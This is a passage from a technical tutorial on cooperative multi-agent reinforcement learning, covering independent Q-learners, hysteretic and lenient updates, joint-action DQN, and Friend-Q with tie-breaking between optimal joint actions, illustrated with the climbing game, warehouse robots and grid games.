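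The evidence on replay is therefore mixed. Early researchers got better results without it, but in *StarCraft* even uncorrected replay was better than none, so replay is worth testing on each new task.

Omidshafiei and colleagues addressed a different replay problem. If the two robots that must pass a pillar on the same side draw separate batches, one may train mostly on successful left passes and the other on successful right passes. They therefore make all agents sample the same episodes and time steps. Robots can do this without communicating during training if they have buffers of the same size and start with the same random seed. Shared sampling pushes their updates in the same direction but does not remove old data.

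A simpler fix is to use a small replay buffer. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends one for independent Q-learning on a team payoff, because the reward signal becomes biased whenever partners' stored behaviour differs from their current policy. With a small buffer, however, the agent can reuse each experience fewer times, which matters when data are hard to collect.

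### Relative overgeneralisation in the climbing game

Some failures remain even when every sample is fresh. In the climbing game, the penalties around (a, a) make an independent learner's average payoffs misleading. The next table shows how two agents progress from random play. It assumes that each learns the exact average payoff of its actions and that both later explore at a rate of 0.05.

| Learner | Partner's behaviour | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Learner's choice |
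|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Random | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | c |
| Agent 2 | Random | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | c |
| Agent 2 | Mostly c | −0.32 | 5.42 | 4.83 | b |
| Agent 1 | Mostly b | −28.82 | 6.27 | 5.88 | b |
| Agent 2 | Mostly b | −28.82 | 6.37 | 0.08 | b |

The agents start at (c, c), where a mismatch loses little reward. Agent 2 then finds that b is a better reply to c, and agent 1 follows. They settle at (b, b) and receive 7 instead of 11. Each agent averages over partners who often fail to match the best action, so it comes to prefer a safe but inferior one. This is called relative overgeneralisation. Matignon and colleagues describe the same structure as a "shadowed equilibrium", because the low payoffs around the best joint action make a safer one look better.

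At (b, b), agent 1's estimate of −28.8 for action a is correct, because playing a against this partner almost always yields −30. Action a would have a higher expected payoff than b only if the partner played a more than about 47% of the time, and b otherwise.

Ordinary exploration can't supply that. Each agent plays action *a* by chance once in 60 steps on average, so they play it together once in 60 × 60 = 3,600 steps. In that time agent 1 tries *a* about 60 times and receives −30 about 58 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the one payoff of 11 raises its estimate for *a* from −28.8 to −24.8, and the next few penalties lower it again.

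How often independent learners coordinate depends on how quickly exploration declines. Matignon and colleagues tested this in the penalty game, a three-action game in which (a, a) and (c, c) give a reward of 10, while (a, c) and (c, a) give −100. They used softmax exploration, where a temperature controls how random the choices are, and multiplied the temperature by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds. With factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.997 and 0.998, plain independent learners found an optimal joint action in 0%, 61.7%, 96.6% and 73.4% of trials. If the temperature falls too quickly, the agents settle on their choices before they have found the good joint actions.

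### Learning more from good outcomes than bad ones

An agent can't tell whether a low reward came from its own poor action or from a partner's exploration. Optimistic methods attribute low rewards mostly to the partner.

The most extreme version is distributed Q-learning, by Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Its update never lowers a value:

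Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← max { Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) }

In a game without randomness, each action's value rises to that of the best joint action containing it. In the climbing game, agent 1's values become 11 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c, and it can learn the 11 from one joint trial of (a, a). Initial values must be low because the update can't correct ones that are too high.

These values do not break ties. In the penalty game, a and c are both worth 10 to each agent, so one may choose a while the other chooses c. To prevent this, Lauer and Riedmiller had each agent remember an action and replace it only when another action's value rose above the remembered action's. *Hysteretic Q-Learning* reports that distributed Q-learning found an optimal joint action in 50.6% of penalty-game trials without this rule. The 2012 survey reports a rate of 100% with it.

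Hysteretic Q-learning, by Matignon and colleagues, reduces the optimism by using two learning rates. With δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, aᵢ), the update is

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + βδ otherwise, where β < α.

Take α = 0.1 and β = 0.01 and suppose that the partner has settled on b. In 60 tries of a, agent 1 receives 11 once, 0 once and −30 58 times. Its estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance:

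0.1 × [(11 − Q) + (0 − Q)] + 0.01 × 58 × (−30 − Q) = 0, so Q ≈ −20.9

This is higher than −28.8 but still far below the value of b, so a hysteretic learner also gets stuck once its partner has settled. Early in training, when the partner plays at random, the same calculation favours a:

| Update rule | Partner's behaviour | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | Random | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
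| Hysteretic, 0.1 and 0.01 | Random | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.42 |
| Full optimism | Random | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Ordinary averaging | Mostly b | −28.82 | 6.27 | 5.88 |
| Hysteretic, 0.1 and 0.01 | Mostly b | −20.90 | 6.92 | 5.99 |
| Full optimism | Mostly b | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Hysteretic agents therefore need to play almost randomly for a long time at the start. In Matignon and colleagues' test, the softmax temperature began at 5,000 and fell by 1% per round, so it stayed above 10 for about 600 of the 7,500 rounds. Over 3,000 trials, hysteretic learners found (a, a) 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.8% for distributed Q-learning and 12.1% for plain independent learners.

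The larger the penalty for a mismatch, the more optimistic the agents need to be. For agent 1 to prefer a to c against a random partner in the climbing game, β must be less than one-seventh of α. Omidshafiei and colleagues got their best results with β at 0.4 to 0.5 of α, but in their tasks mismatched agents only missed a reward.

The deep version combines hysteretic updates with recurrent DQNs and synchronised replay. An existing DQN can be adapted by multiplying a sample's loss by β/α whenever the target is below the current estimate. The tests used grids that wrap around at the edges, and agents received a reward of 1 only if they caught the targets simultaneously. With two agents and one target on an 8 × 8 grid, the hysteretic version reached an average return of 0.76, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary one. With two targets that the agents sometimes could not see, ordinary networks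 became unstable on the 5 × 5 grid and learned nothing on larger ones, while hysteretic networks learned on all of them. Any β from 0.1 to 0.6 of the normal rate gave good coordination, so β did not need fine tuning in these tests.

### When the rewards themselves are random

Optimistic learning assumes that a bad outcome is caused by a partner's action. If the environment is random, a good outcome may just be luck. Suppose that (b, b) in the climbing game pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its average is still 7, but a fully optimistic agent values b at 14 and a at 11, so it prefers b. A hysteretic agent with learning rates of 0.1 for increases and 0.01 for decreases, and a partner that mostly plays b, values b at about 12.6. The true value of b with that partner is 6.27, and no joint action pays more than 11 on average.

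Matignon and colleagues tested a climbing game in which only the payoff for (b, b) was random, with an average of 7. Hysteretic learners found (a, a) in 82% of trials. Distributed Q-learning found it in 7%, compared with 100% in the ordinary game. When all payoffs were random, hysteretic learners never found it.

Poor sensors can have the same effect as random rewards. In the 2012 pursuit task with four predators, many different positions of its teammates looked the same to an agent, so identical observations led to different outcomes. Distributed Q-learners failed to coordinate, while plain independent learners eventually succeeded.

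Lenient learning starts optimistic and becomes more realistic with experience. Each pair of state and action has a temperature T, which starts high and falls with each visit. The agent skips a downward update with probability

l(s, a) = 1 − exp(−K × T(s, a))

where the constant K sets how strongly temperature affects leniency. For example, suppose K = 2, T starts at 1, and each visit multiplies it by 0.995. The agent skips 86% of downward updates at first, 52% after 200 visits and about 1% after 1,000. On average, skipping 90% of them has the same effect as a hysteretic β of one-tenth of α.

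A table can hold one temperature per state and action, but a DQN that reads images rarely sees the same input twice. Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, grouped similar images by compressing them with a second network and stored a temperature for each group and action. They recorded the leniency with each sample when it entered the buffer. An earlier attempt to use leniency to choose which samples to store had worked poorly.

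They also found that temperatures fell too quickly in difficult parts of the task, so they designed a decay schedule that keeps the agent lenient until it has reliable values for later steps. In simulated tasks where two agents carry an object together, hysteretic DQNs did well when rewards were fixed, but lenient DQNs were more likely to learn the best policy when rewards were random. Lenient DQNs have more settings to tune, however, and must keep track of temperatures.

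Likelihood Q-learning estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. Amato explains that the agent learns less from experiences that are unlikely under its current estimates, since a partner's exploration may have caused them. A newly discovered good joint action can also look unlikely, so the method benefits from some added optimism. Combining it with hysteretic recurrent DQNs worked better than using those networks alone.

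### What researchers have proved about convergence

A proof that independent learners converge must account for partners whose behavior keeps changing and for agents that may choose different optimal actions. Existing proofs do this by restricting the game or the order of learning.

| Learner | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One Q-learner with fixed partners | Table of values, full state visible | Converges to the best reply to those partners |
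| Agents that learn in turn while the others stay fixed | Agents agree on whose turn it is, and each finds its best reply | Reaches a joint policy that no agent can improve alone |
| All agents run plain Q-learning at once | General cooperative game | No general guarantee; conditions for convergence are an open question |
| Distributed Q-learning with remembered actions | Table of values, full state visible, no randomness in the environment | Converges to the team's optimum |
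| Any known method | Partial observability | No guarantee of reaching the team's optimum |

The last row and the open question are from the September 2026 version of Amato's introduction. Learning in turn does not solve the climbing game, because (b, b) satisfies the condition in the second row. Amato contrasts these results with those for policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and provably converge to a local optimum under mild assumptions.

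Some specially designed independent learners provably reach the team optimum in games with random transitions if every agent observes the full state. Lauer and Riedmiller also published an algorithm in 2004, with a proof, that identifies joint actions by their position in matching lists. Matignon and colleagues judge it impractical for games with many states because the lists grow with the number of joint actions. The evidence for hysteretic and lenient learning is experimental. None of these proofs covers neural networks trained on replayed data, so independent DQN can only be checked by testing the trained team.

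### Larger teams and recent experiments

More agents make the shared reward noisier. In a penalty game with random rewards, Matignon and colleagues found that plain independent learners reached an optimal joint action in 98% of trials with three agents but 6% with four. The number of agents is not the only factor, however. In a simulated surface of 270 small actuators that push an object towards a goal, only about 16 actuators need to coordinate at any moment. After 300 trials, plain learners moved the object to the goal in about 20 steps, compared with about three for the best possible path, but their policies remained unstable.

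In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents to reach a common goal on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells. All agents shared one Double DQN and had identifiers. Yamaguchi measured how often all agents reached the goal and how much the temporal-difference error, the gap between target and estimate, varied during training. Agents coordinated on small, sparsely occupied grids. As the grids became larger or more crowded, the success rate fell towards zero, and training passed through a zone in which coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed.

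Yamaguchi attributes the collapse to changes in partners' policies. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because crowded grids are also harder to navigate and each setting ran for at most 1,500 episodes. When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers, the error variance stayed low, but the agents never reached the coordinated regime. Low error variance is therefore not evidence that a team has learned to cooperate.

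A shared network can also spread one agent's exploration to the others. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had 900 agents play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, all using one Double DQN. Cooperation collapsed as early exploration increased. Splitting the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. Adding signals for training progress and exploration to the input, similar to the fingerprints used to handle stale replay, delayed the collapse. In a prisoner's dilemma, though, each agent gains by defecting, so the result applies only indirectly to teams that share one reward.

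### Symptoms and checks

Different failures can produce similar learning curves. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) warn in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that fixing one problem of independent learners often leaves them vulnerable to others. For example, optimism counters relative overgeneralisation but makes random rewards more misleading. It is safest to change one thing at a time and to run each check with several random seeds.

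| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Return rises, then repeatedly collapses | Partners' policies keep changing | Freeze all agents but one and continue training. If its return settles, the partners' learning caused the collapses. |
| Training improves with a smaller buffer | Stale replay data | Compare errors on the oldest and newest samples, then add a fingerprint and compare again. |
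| Return is stable but below what the task allows | Relative overgeneralisation | Script the joint action you think is best and measure its return. Then fix one agent to its part and see whether the other learns to match it. |
| Each agent's choice works with some partner action, but the team fails | Tied joint actions | List each agent's nearly equal actions and play every combination. |
| Predicted values exceed the returns the team earns | Too much optimism, or bias from the maximum | Compare the value at the start of an episode with the actual discounted return. Repeat with β = α, and with a Double DQN target if the first run lacked one. |
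| The team does well in tests but poorly in training | Too much combined exploration | Calculate 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ and retrain with a smaller ε. |
| All agents do the same thing | Shared network without a working identifier | Feed the network one observation with different identifiers and compare the values. |
| Errors are small but the team rarely succeeds | Agents have settled into uncoordinated behaviour | Measure team success with exploration off, and do not rely on the training loss. |

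## Training one network over all joint actions

Independent learners struggle because each one learns while its partners are changing. Joint-action DQN avoids this by using ordinary DQN to train the whole team as a single agent whose action is the joint action. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), which applies the method to maintenance planning, therefore classes it as a single-agent algorithm.

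### The algorithm

For two warehouse robots with five actions each, the steps are:

1. Number the joint actions. If each robot's actions run from 0 to 4, number 5a₁ + a₂ can stand for the pair (a₁, a₂). Output 17 then means that robot 1 takes action 3 and robot 2 takes action 2.
2. Create one Q-network with 25 outputs, a target network with the same weights, and one replay buffer. The input is the full state or, under partial observability, the joint history, which combines every robot's past observations and actions.
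3. At each step, collect the robots' observations. With probability ε, pick one of the 25 joint actions at random. Otherwise pick the one with the highest value. Send each robot its part.
4. Store the state, the number of the joint action, the team reward and the next state as a single record.
5. Draw a batch and move Q(s, **a**) towards y = r + γ Q(s′, argmax Q(s′, **a**′; θ); θ⁻), where the argmax runs over all 25 joint actions. If the episode ended, y = r.
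6. Copy the weights into the target network at intervals and lower ε on a schedule.

### Why non-stationarity and miscoordination disappear

The probability of moving from s to s′ depends only on s and the joint action. No other agent is learning, so these probabilities stay the same throughout training. Old transitions in the buffer therefore remain correct samples of the joint action's effect in that state, so replay needs neither importance weights nor fingerprints. With a table of values and a fully observable state, the convergence guarantee for single-agent Q-learning applies to the whole team.

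Joint actions with equal values also do no harm, because the controller chooses for all the agents at once. For example, two robots can't end up on different sides of a pillar.

In the climbing game, the −30 penalties no longer lower the estimate for (a, a), because each joint action has its own estimate. Suppose the controller has settled on (b, b), worth 7, and explores with ε = 0.05. It tries (a, a) once in 180 steps on average, compared with once in 3,600 for two agents that explore separately. With a table, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, the value of (a, a) passes 7 on the tenth try, after about 1,800 steps. The controller then switches to the best joint action.

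### What the controller needs when the team acts

The controller needs what Amato calls "fast, free, and perfect communication" to collect observations and deliver actions. The reward is needed only during training. If all agents observe the same information, each can run its own copy of the network instead of relying on the controller.

Lost messages can reduce the team's reward. Suppose the controller orders (a, a) in the climbing game and each agent independently misses its order 10% of the time. If an agent without orders plays c, the team averages 0.81 × 11 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.01 × 5 = 8.96. If it plays b instead, the average falls to 3.58, below the 7 the team would get from ordering (b, b). The designer should therefore choose the fallback action deliberately and simulate lost messages during training, so that the Q-values account for them.

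### Growth of the output layer

With n agents that each have k actions, the network needs kⁿ outputs. The table is for a last hidden layer of 128 units, so each output adds 129 weights. The last column gives the average number of visits to a state between random tries of a particular joint action when ε = 0.05.

| Team | Joint actions | Weights in the last layer | Visits between random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
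| 2 agents, 4 actions | 16 | 2,064 | 320 |
| 2 agents, 5 actions | 25 | 3,225 | 500 |
| 5 agents, 4 actions | 1,024 | 132,096 | 20,480 |
| 6 agents, 5 actions | 15,625 | 2.0 million | 312,500 |
| 10 agents, 5 actions | 9,765,625 | 1.26 billion | 195 million |

At four bytes per weight, the last layer for ten agents takes about 5 GB, and the target network needs as much again.

A network can instead take the joint action as part of its input and return a single value. For ten agents with five actions, that means 50 extra inputs instead of 9.8 million outputs. The network can also generalise more easily between joint actions that share some of the agents' choices. However, *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that finding the maximum then requires one forward pass for each action, whereas a network with one output per action needs a single pass. A batch of 32 transitions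 requires 32,768 passes with 1,024 joint actions and 312.5 million with 9,765,625 joint actions. *NFQ2.0* (2025) compared the two designs on the one-agent task of balancing a pole on a cart and found little difference in the quality of the policies. For small teams, one output per joint action is therefore the simpler choice.

A central supervisor can avoid both problems by choosing one agent's action at a time. In *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (Aso-Mollar and Onaindia, 2025), the supervisor's input is the state and the actions it has already assigned. The environment advances only after every agent has been assigned an action. For six agents with five actions each, the supervisor has five outputs instead of 15,625, but it must distinguish 3,906 versions of each state, one for every partial assignment.

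Aso-Mollar and Onaindia trained the supervisor with a policy-gradient method, so the results are only indirect evidence for DQN. In a traffic task with four cars, the best of 100 test runs scored −0.34, close to the optimum, but the average was −1,860 because of collisions. They suspect that their approach favours tasks in which agents can act independently. A DQN version should apply the discount once per joint action, because a factor of 0.99 at each of ten assignments would multiply to about 0.90.

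### Overestimation with many joint actions

The maximum in the Bellman target tends to select a joint action whose estimate is too high. The table shows the average overestimate when all joint actions are equally good and their estimation errors are independent, either uniform between −1 and 1 or normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimates | Example with five actions each | Uniform errors | Normal errors | Upper bound, normal errors |
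|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One robot | 0.67 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 25 | Two robots | 0.92 | 1.97 | 2.54 |
| 625 | Four robots | 0.997 | 3.10 | 3.59 |

The uniform column uses the formula (m − 1)/(m + 1) from van Hasselt and colleagues. Its values level off because no single error can exceed 1. Normal errors have no such limit, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *QSIM* that the excess is at most σ√(2 ln m), where σ is the standard deviation and m the number of joint actions. For a fixed number of actions per agent, this bound grows with the square root of the team size.

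The excess also accumulates from step to step. In a long task with γ = 0.9 and errors of the same size in every state, the Q-values end up too high by γ/(1 − γ) = 9 times the excess from one maximum. With normal errors, the overestimate is about 10 for five estimates and 28 for 625.

These figures are somewhat high for a real network, because its outputs share hidden layers, so their errors are correlated, and because errors rarely change which joint action is chosen when one is clearly superior. Van Hasselt and colleagues also derive the smallest possible excess, √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. When C = 1, it falls from 0.5 for five joint actions to 0.04 for 625. Overestimation therefore typically grows with the number of joint actions, but this is not guaranteed.

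If the errors of the current and target networks were independent, Double DQN would remove the excess in the example completely. If the errors are normal with correlation ρ, a fraction ρ of the excess remains. With ρ = 0.5 and 625 joint actions, the remaining excess is 1.55, more than ordinary DQN's 1.16 with five actions. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) also describes Double DQN as a partial remedy and trains two Q-functions that supply each other's targets. Neither method provides data on joint actions that the team has rarely tried.

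### Thin coverage of joint actions

Under epsilon-greedy exploration with m joint actions, the controller takes its preferred joint action with probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others with probability ε/m. When m = 1,024 and ε = 0.05, it takes the preferred one about 19,500 times as often as any other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that these frequencies act as weights in the training loss, so the network fits common joint actions closely and rare ones poorly. They demonstrated the resulting errors with value decomposition, but the weighting comes from the replay buffer, so it also applies to joint-action DQN.

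The agents can also explore separately during training. For two robots with five actions each and ε = 0.05, separate exploration raises the chance of each joint action in which one robot deviates from the greedy joint action from 0.2% to 0.96%, and lowers the chance of each one in which both deviate from 0.2% to 0.01%. It is therefore better for refining a good joint action, while choosing a random joint action for the whole team is better for escaping a trap such as (b, b).

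Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) measured coverage directly in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*. Two predators with 25 joint actions hunted two prey that were also learning, and each team stored its values in a table. On a 5 × 5 grid, in 14–27% of visits to a state, the predators had never tried the joint action they rated best there. On an 8 × 8 grid with the same 200,000 training episodes, the figure was 80–94%. Untried joint actions looked best because values started at zero and most rewards were negative.

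Better coverage went with better results. Atif and colleagues compared predators that took the best joint action with predators that used the same kind of table but averaged over the partner's possible moves. On the small grid, taking the best joint action cut the capture time from 40.8 to 23.7 steps when the prey were faster and stamina was unlimited, but it helped little or not at all in other settings. On the larger grid, taking the best joint action made the predators 6–15% slower in training. One predator could catch prey alone, so the task rewarded coordination less than carrying a shelf would.

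### Power allocation with 64 and 1,024 joint actions

Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, tested joint-action DQN on a problem small enough for it. At every step, a base station chooses a transmit power of 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts for each user, which gives 64 joint actions for three users and 1,024 for five. The simulator draws each user's channel strength hᵢ afresh from between 0.1 and 1. The reward is the total data rate minus a charge for power:

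r = Σ [ log₂(1 + pᵢhᵢ) − 0.1pᵢ ]

The network had hidden layers of 64 and 128 units. Training lasted 50,000 steps, and ε fell from 1 to 0.05 over the first half. The controller therefore tried each joint action at random about 225 times with three users but only 14 times with five. The table gives average data rates and standard deviations over ten runs.

| Method | 3 users, 64 joint actions | 5 users, 1,024 joint actions |
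|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.22 ± 0.02 | 3.71 ± 0.01 |
| 2 watts for every user | 3.07 ± 0.02 | 5.12 ± 0.02 |
| Joint-action DQN | 2.72 ± 0.94 | 3.66 ± 0.98 |
| Joint-action DQN with Double DQN and dueling | 3.27 ± 0.55 | 4.45 ± 0.95 |
| Network trained on immediate reward only | 4.01 ± 0.02 | 6.69 ± 0.02 |

A dueling network estimates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each joint action. With five users, plain joint-action DQN did no better than random choice, and quadrupling its training steps raised its score only to 3.94 in three runs.

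The results of Iradukunda and colleagues suggest a cause other than the large output layer, which they blame. The network trained on immediate rewards had the same 1,024 outputs and the same number of steps, and it came close to the best possible result. Using more power always increases this reward, even on the weakest channel, so the best joint action is 3 watts for every agent in every state. The immediate-reward network used almost exactly that much power.

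DQN had a harder target to learn. With γ = 0.99, its target includes future rewards that add up to a few hundred, while cutting one user's power from 3 to 2 watts changes the value by only about 0.2. Because the controller's choice does not affect the next channel strengths, the future rewards are the same on average for every joint action and only add noise. A dueling network can capture this shared part in its state value, which may explain some of the improvement. Iradukunda and colleagues added the dueling network and Double DQN at the same time, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

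In a harder version, the users' signals interfered, so the best power for one user depended on the power the others chose. With five users, joint-action DQN scored 1.35 and random choice scored 1.32. Independent DQNs that saw only their own user's channel scored 1.37, and the immediate-reward network scored 2.02. Iradukunda and colleagues did not train a joint-action network for ten users, which would have needed about a million outputs.

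### Symptoms and when to stop

Some problems are specific to a large set of joint actions, and simple checks can identify them:

- The controller often prefers joint actions it has hardly tried. Count how often the top-rated joint action in each state, or group of similar states, appears in the data. If the count is usually near zero, extend exploration before changing anything else.
- Predicted values rise above the returns that the team earns. Use a Double DQN target, and check whether the gap widens when you add agents or actions.
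- Results vary widely between random seeds, as they did in the power-allocation task. Try a dueling network. If actions do not affect later states, set γ to 0.
- The team does worse than it would by repeating one sensible joint action. Giving every user 2 watts would have exposed the failure with five users.
- The team succeeds in simulation but fails in use. Replay the test with delayed and missing messages.

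Adding up ε over the planned training steps and dividing by kⁿ, the number of joint actions, gives an estimate of how often the controller will try each joint action at random. Fourteen tries of each were enough for the immediate-reward network, but the same joint action was best in every state of that task, and tasks where the best choice depends on the state need more. If the estimate is below one, the controller will never try many of the joint actions at random, and a joint-action DQN with one output per joint action is the wrong method. With ten agents and five actions each, a million steps would cover at most about a tenth of the joint actions, even if every step were random.

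For smaller teams, it makes sense to abandon the joint network if a version with Double DQN, a dueling network and several times the training data still can't beat independent DQN or a fixed joint action. Value decomposition is the usual next step, since it needs only 50 per-agent outputs for those ten agents. A joint network is unsuitable for a team of any size if the agents observe different things and can't communicate at every step, because the controller lacks the input it needs to choose an action.

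## Training separate networks over joint actions: Friend-Q

In Friend-Q, from Littman's 2001 paper, each agent plays its part of the joint action with the highest value by its own estimates. Unlike joint-action DQN, Friend-Q has no controller. Most of its problems arise because the agents have to arrive at the same joint action separately, without exchanging orders.

### What one agent stores and does

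In a deep version, robot 1 of the two warehouse robots follows these steps, and robot 2 does the same with its own networks and buffer:

1. Create a Q-network with 25 outputs, one for each joint action, plus a target network and a replay buffer.
2. Observe the full state and find the output with the highest value. If it is output 17, the joint action (3, 2), play action 3.
3. With probability ε, play one of its own five actions at random instead.
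4. Find out what robot 2 did. Store the state, the joint action that the robots actually played, the reward and the next state.
5. Train on a batch with the same target as joint-action DQN, using robot 1's own networks.

Step 4 keeps wrong guesses out of the data. Suppose robot 1 took action 3 expecting its partner to take action 2, but the partner took action 4 and the robots dropped the shelf. Training on this record lowers the value of (3, 4) and leaves the value of (3, 2) unchanged, whereas an independent learner would lower its value for action 3 as a whole.

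### Correct values, failed coordination

Friend-Q has a convergence theorem, but it does not cover DQNs. As Bab and Brafman state it, each agent's table converges to the correct values of the joint actions under two conditions. The agents must try every joint action infinitely often in every state, and the learning rates for each pair of state and joint action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies the second condition. Bab and Brafman used 1/n^0.5000001, which shrinks about as slowly as the theorem allows.

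The partner's policy does not appear in these conditions, because records of joint actions stay correct when that policy changes and the target does not depend on it. Two robots that always moved at random would still learn the correct values.

To turn correct values into good behaviour, the agents must also reduce their exploration towards zero while still trying every joint action infinitely often. A single agent can do this by exploring with probability 1/t at step t, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Bab and Brafman warn that the same schedule fails for a team. If two agents decide separately whether to explore, both explore at step t with probability 1/t², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.64. Joint actions in which neither agent makes its preferred move occur only when both explore, so the team tries them a finite number of times.

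The agents must also make the same choice when several joint actions are equally good.

### Ties between optimal joint actions

Melo and Ribeiro (2008), in *Emerging coordination in infinite team Markov games*, describe a game in which two agents each choose between two actions and lose 20 if their choices don't match. If both matching pairs give a reward of 10, one agent may aim for the first pair and the other for the second. The shelf-carrying robots face the same choice at a pillar. If both robots have learned the values perfectly and each breaks the tie by flipping a coin, they match half the time. Their average reward is then (10 − 20)/2 = −5, although each expects 10.

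The robots lose more when they face several such choices in a row. Suppose they must pass four pillars, receive 1 after the fourth, and end the episode with nothing if they drop the shelf. They get through once in sixteen attempts on average. With γ = 0.9, the correct value at the first pillar is 0.9³ = 0.729, and a single controller with the same values would earn that every time. The two robots average 0.046. More training can't help because the values are already right.

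A tie between best joint actions is harmless if every combination of the agents' individual actions from those joint actions is also a best joint action. Adams and colleagues built a task in which two agents must reach opposite corners of a grid at the same moment. For an agent in the middle of the grid heading for the upper left corner, moving up is as good as moving left. Either move brings it one step closer whatever its partner does, so the agents don't need to agree on it. They do need to agree on who takes which corner.

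The simplest remedy is for the agents to number the joint actions in the same way before training and each pick the lowest-numbered of the best ones. This works as long as they see the same ties. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, point out that agents whose rewards carry independent noise "may never perceive a tie". For example, one agent might estimate the values of two equally good joint actions as 10.1 and 9.9 while the other estimates them as 9.9 and 10.1. Neither sees a tie, so they choose different joint actions.

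### When Friend-Q equals joint-action DQN

Agents that share every input avoid this problem. Suppose two robots start with identical weights, store the same records in the same order, draw the same batches and refresh their target networks at the same steps. Their weights then stay identical after every update, so both rate the same joint action highest, and they break exact ties by the same rule. The pair therefore plays the joint action that a joint-action DQN with those weights would choose. The robots can explore separately, because both store the joint action that resulted.

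Different starting weights or batches break the equality. How often the agents then disagree depends on how close the best joint actions are in value. The table is for two joint actions with no part in common, such as left-left and right-right. It assumes that each robot's error in estimating the difference in value between them is normally distributed and independent of its partner's error.

| True gap, in standard deviations of the error | Each robot prefers the better one | Both choose the same one | Same choice at four pillars in a row |
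|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 11% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 29% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 83% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

Once training stops, a pair of robots makes the same choices every time, so it either always fails at a given pillar or never does. The percentages are therefore the share of trained pairs that would succeed, and testing only one pair can be very misleading.

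Robots that train on the same records from different starting weights make partly similar errors. If two robots' errors have correlation ρ, the chance that they break an exact tie the same way is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. For ρ = 0.9 this is 86%, so nearly half of such pairs would still fail at least once over four pillars in a row.

Wang and Sandholm address this by having agents count every joint action within a tolerance of the maximum as optimal. The tolerance shrinks to zero more slowly than the estimates converge. With a tolerance of 0.5, the robots above would both treat the two joint actions as tied and choose the lower-numbered one. The robots can still disagree when the true gap is close to the tolerance. If the lower-numbered action is 0.5 worse, one robot may estimate the gap at 0.45 and accept the action while the other estimates 0.55 and rejects it. In a symmetrical warehouse, exact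 ties should be far more common than gaps of just that size.

Their method, optimal adaptive learning (OAL), also needs no convention. Each agent remembers the last m joint actions in a state and draws k of them at random. If the partners' sampled actions all fit one optimal joint action, and the sample contains an optimal joint action, the agent repeats its part of the most recent one. Otherwise it plays its best reply to the sampled actions. Agents that coordinate by chance therefore tend to keep doing so. Wang and Sandholm proved that OAL reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1 if m is at least k(n + 2) for n agents.

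The memory requires agents to revisit the same state, which a robot with continuous sensor readings may never do. Melo and Ribeiro extended the selection rule to infinitely many states by drawing on past plays in the most similar states. Their proof assumes the agents already know the correct values, so it does not cover values that a network is still learning.

### Bab and Brafman's grid games

Bab and Brafman compared these approaches in games small enough for tables. Every agent saw the full state and its partners' actions, and all values started at zero, so the Friend-Q agents' values stayed identical. Any failure therefore came from how the agents explored or chose, and not from disagreement about values. They tested several versions of Friend-Q:

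- In the uncoordinated version, agents explore separately and have no rule for ties.
- The coordinated version adds a common order over joint actions but leaves exploration separate.
- In the deterministic version, the agents also explore at the same moments and always try the joint action they have tried least.

OAL and R-max served as comparison methods. R-max builds a model of the environment and assumes a very high reward for any joint action it has tried fewer than a set number of times, so it explores until little is left to learn. It makes no random choices, so agents with the same data and the same ordering of joint actions always choose the same joint action.

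In Game 1, two agents must swap sides on a small grid without entering the same cell. The game has 71 states, a reward of 48 at the goal and 11 optimal equilibria, all of which take four steps. Each method ran 100 times, mostly for 10 million rounds. The table gives the number of runs by the length of the route the agents had learned when moves always succeeded.

| Method | 4 steps (optimal) | 5 steps | 6 or more | Never reached the goal |
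|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-Q, uncoordinated | 62 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Friend-Q, coordinated | 49 | 49 | 2 | 0 |
| Friend-Q, exploring at the same moments only | 47 | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Friend-Q, deterministic | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OAL, ε-greedy | 26 | 62 | 12 | 0 |
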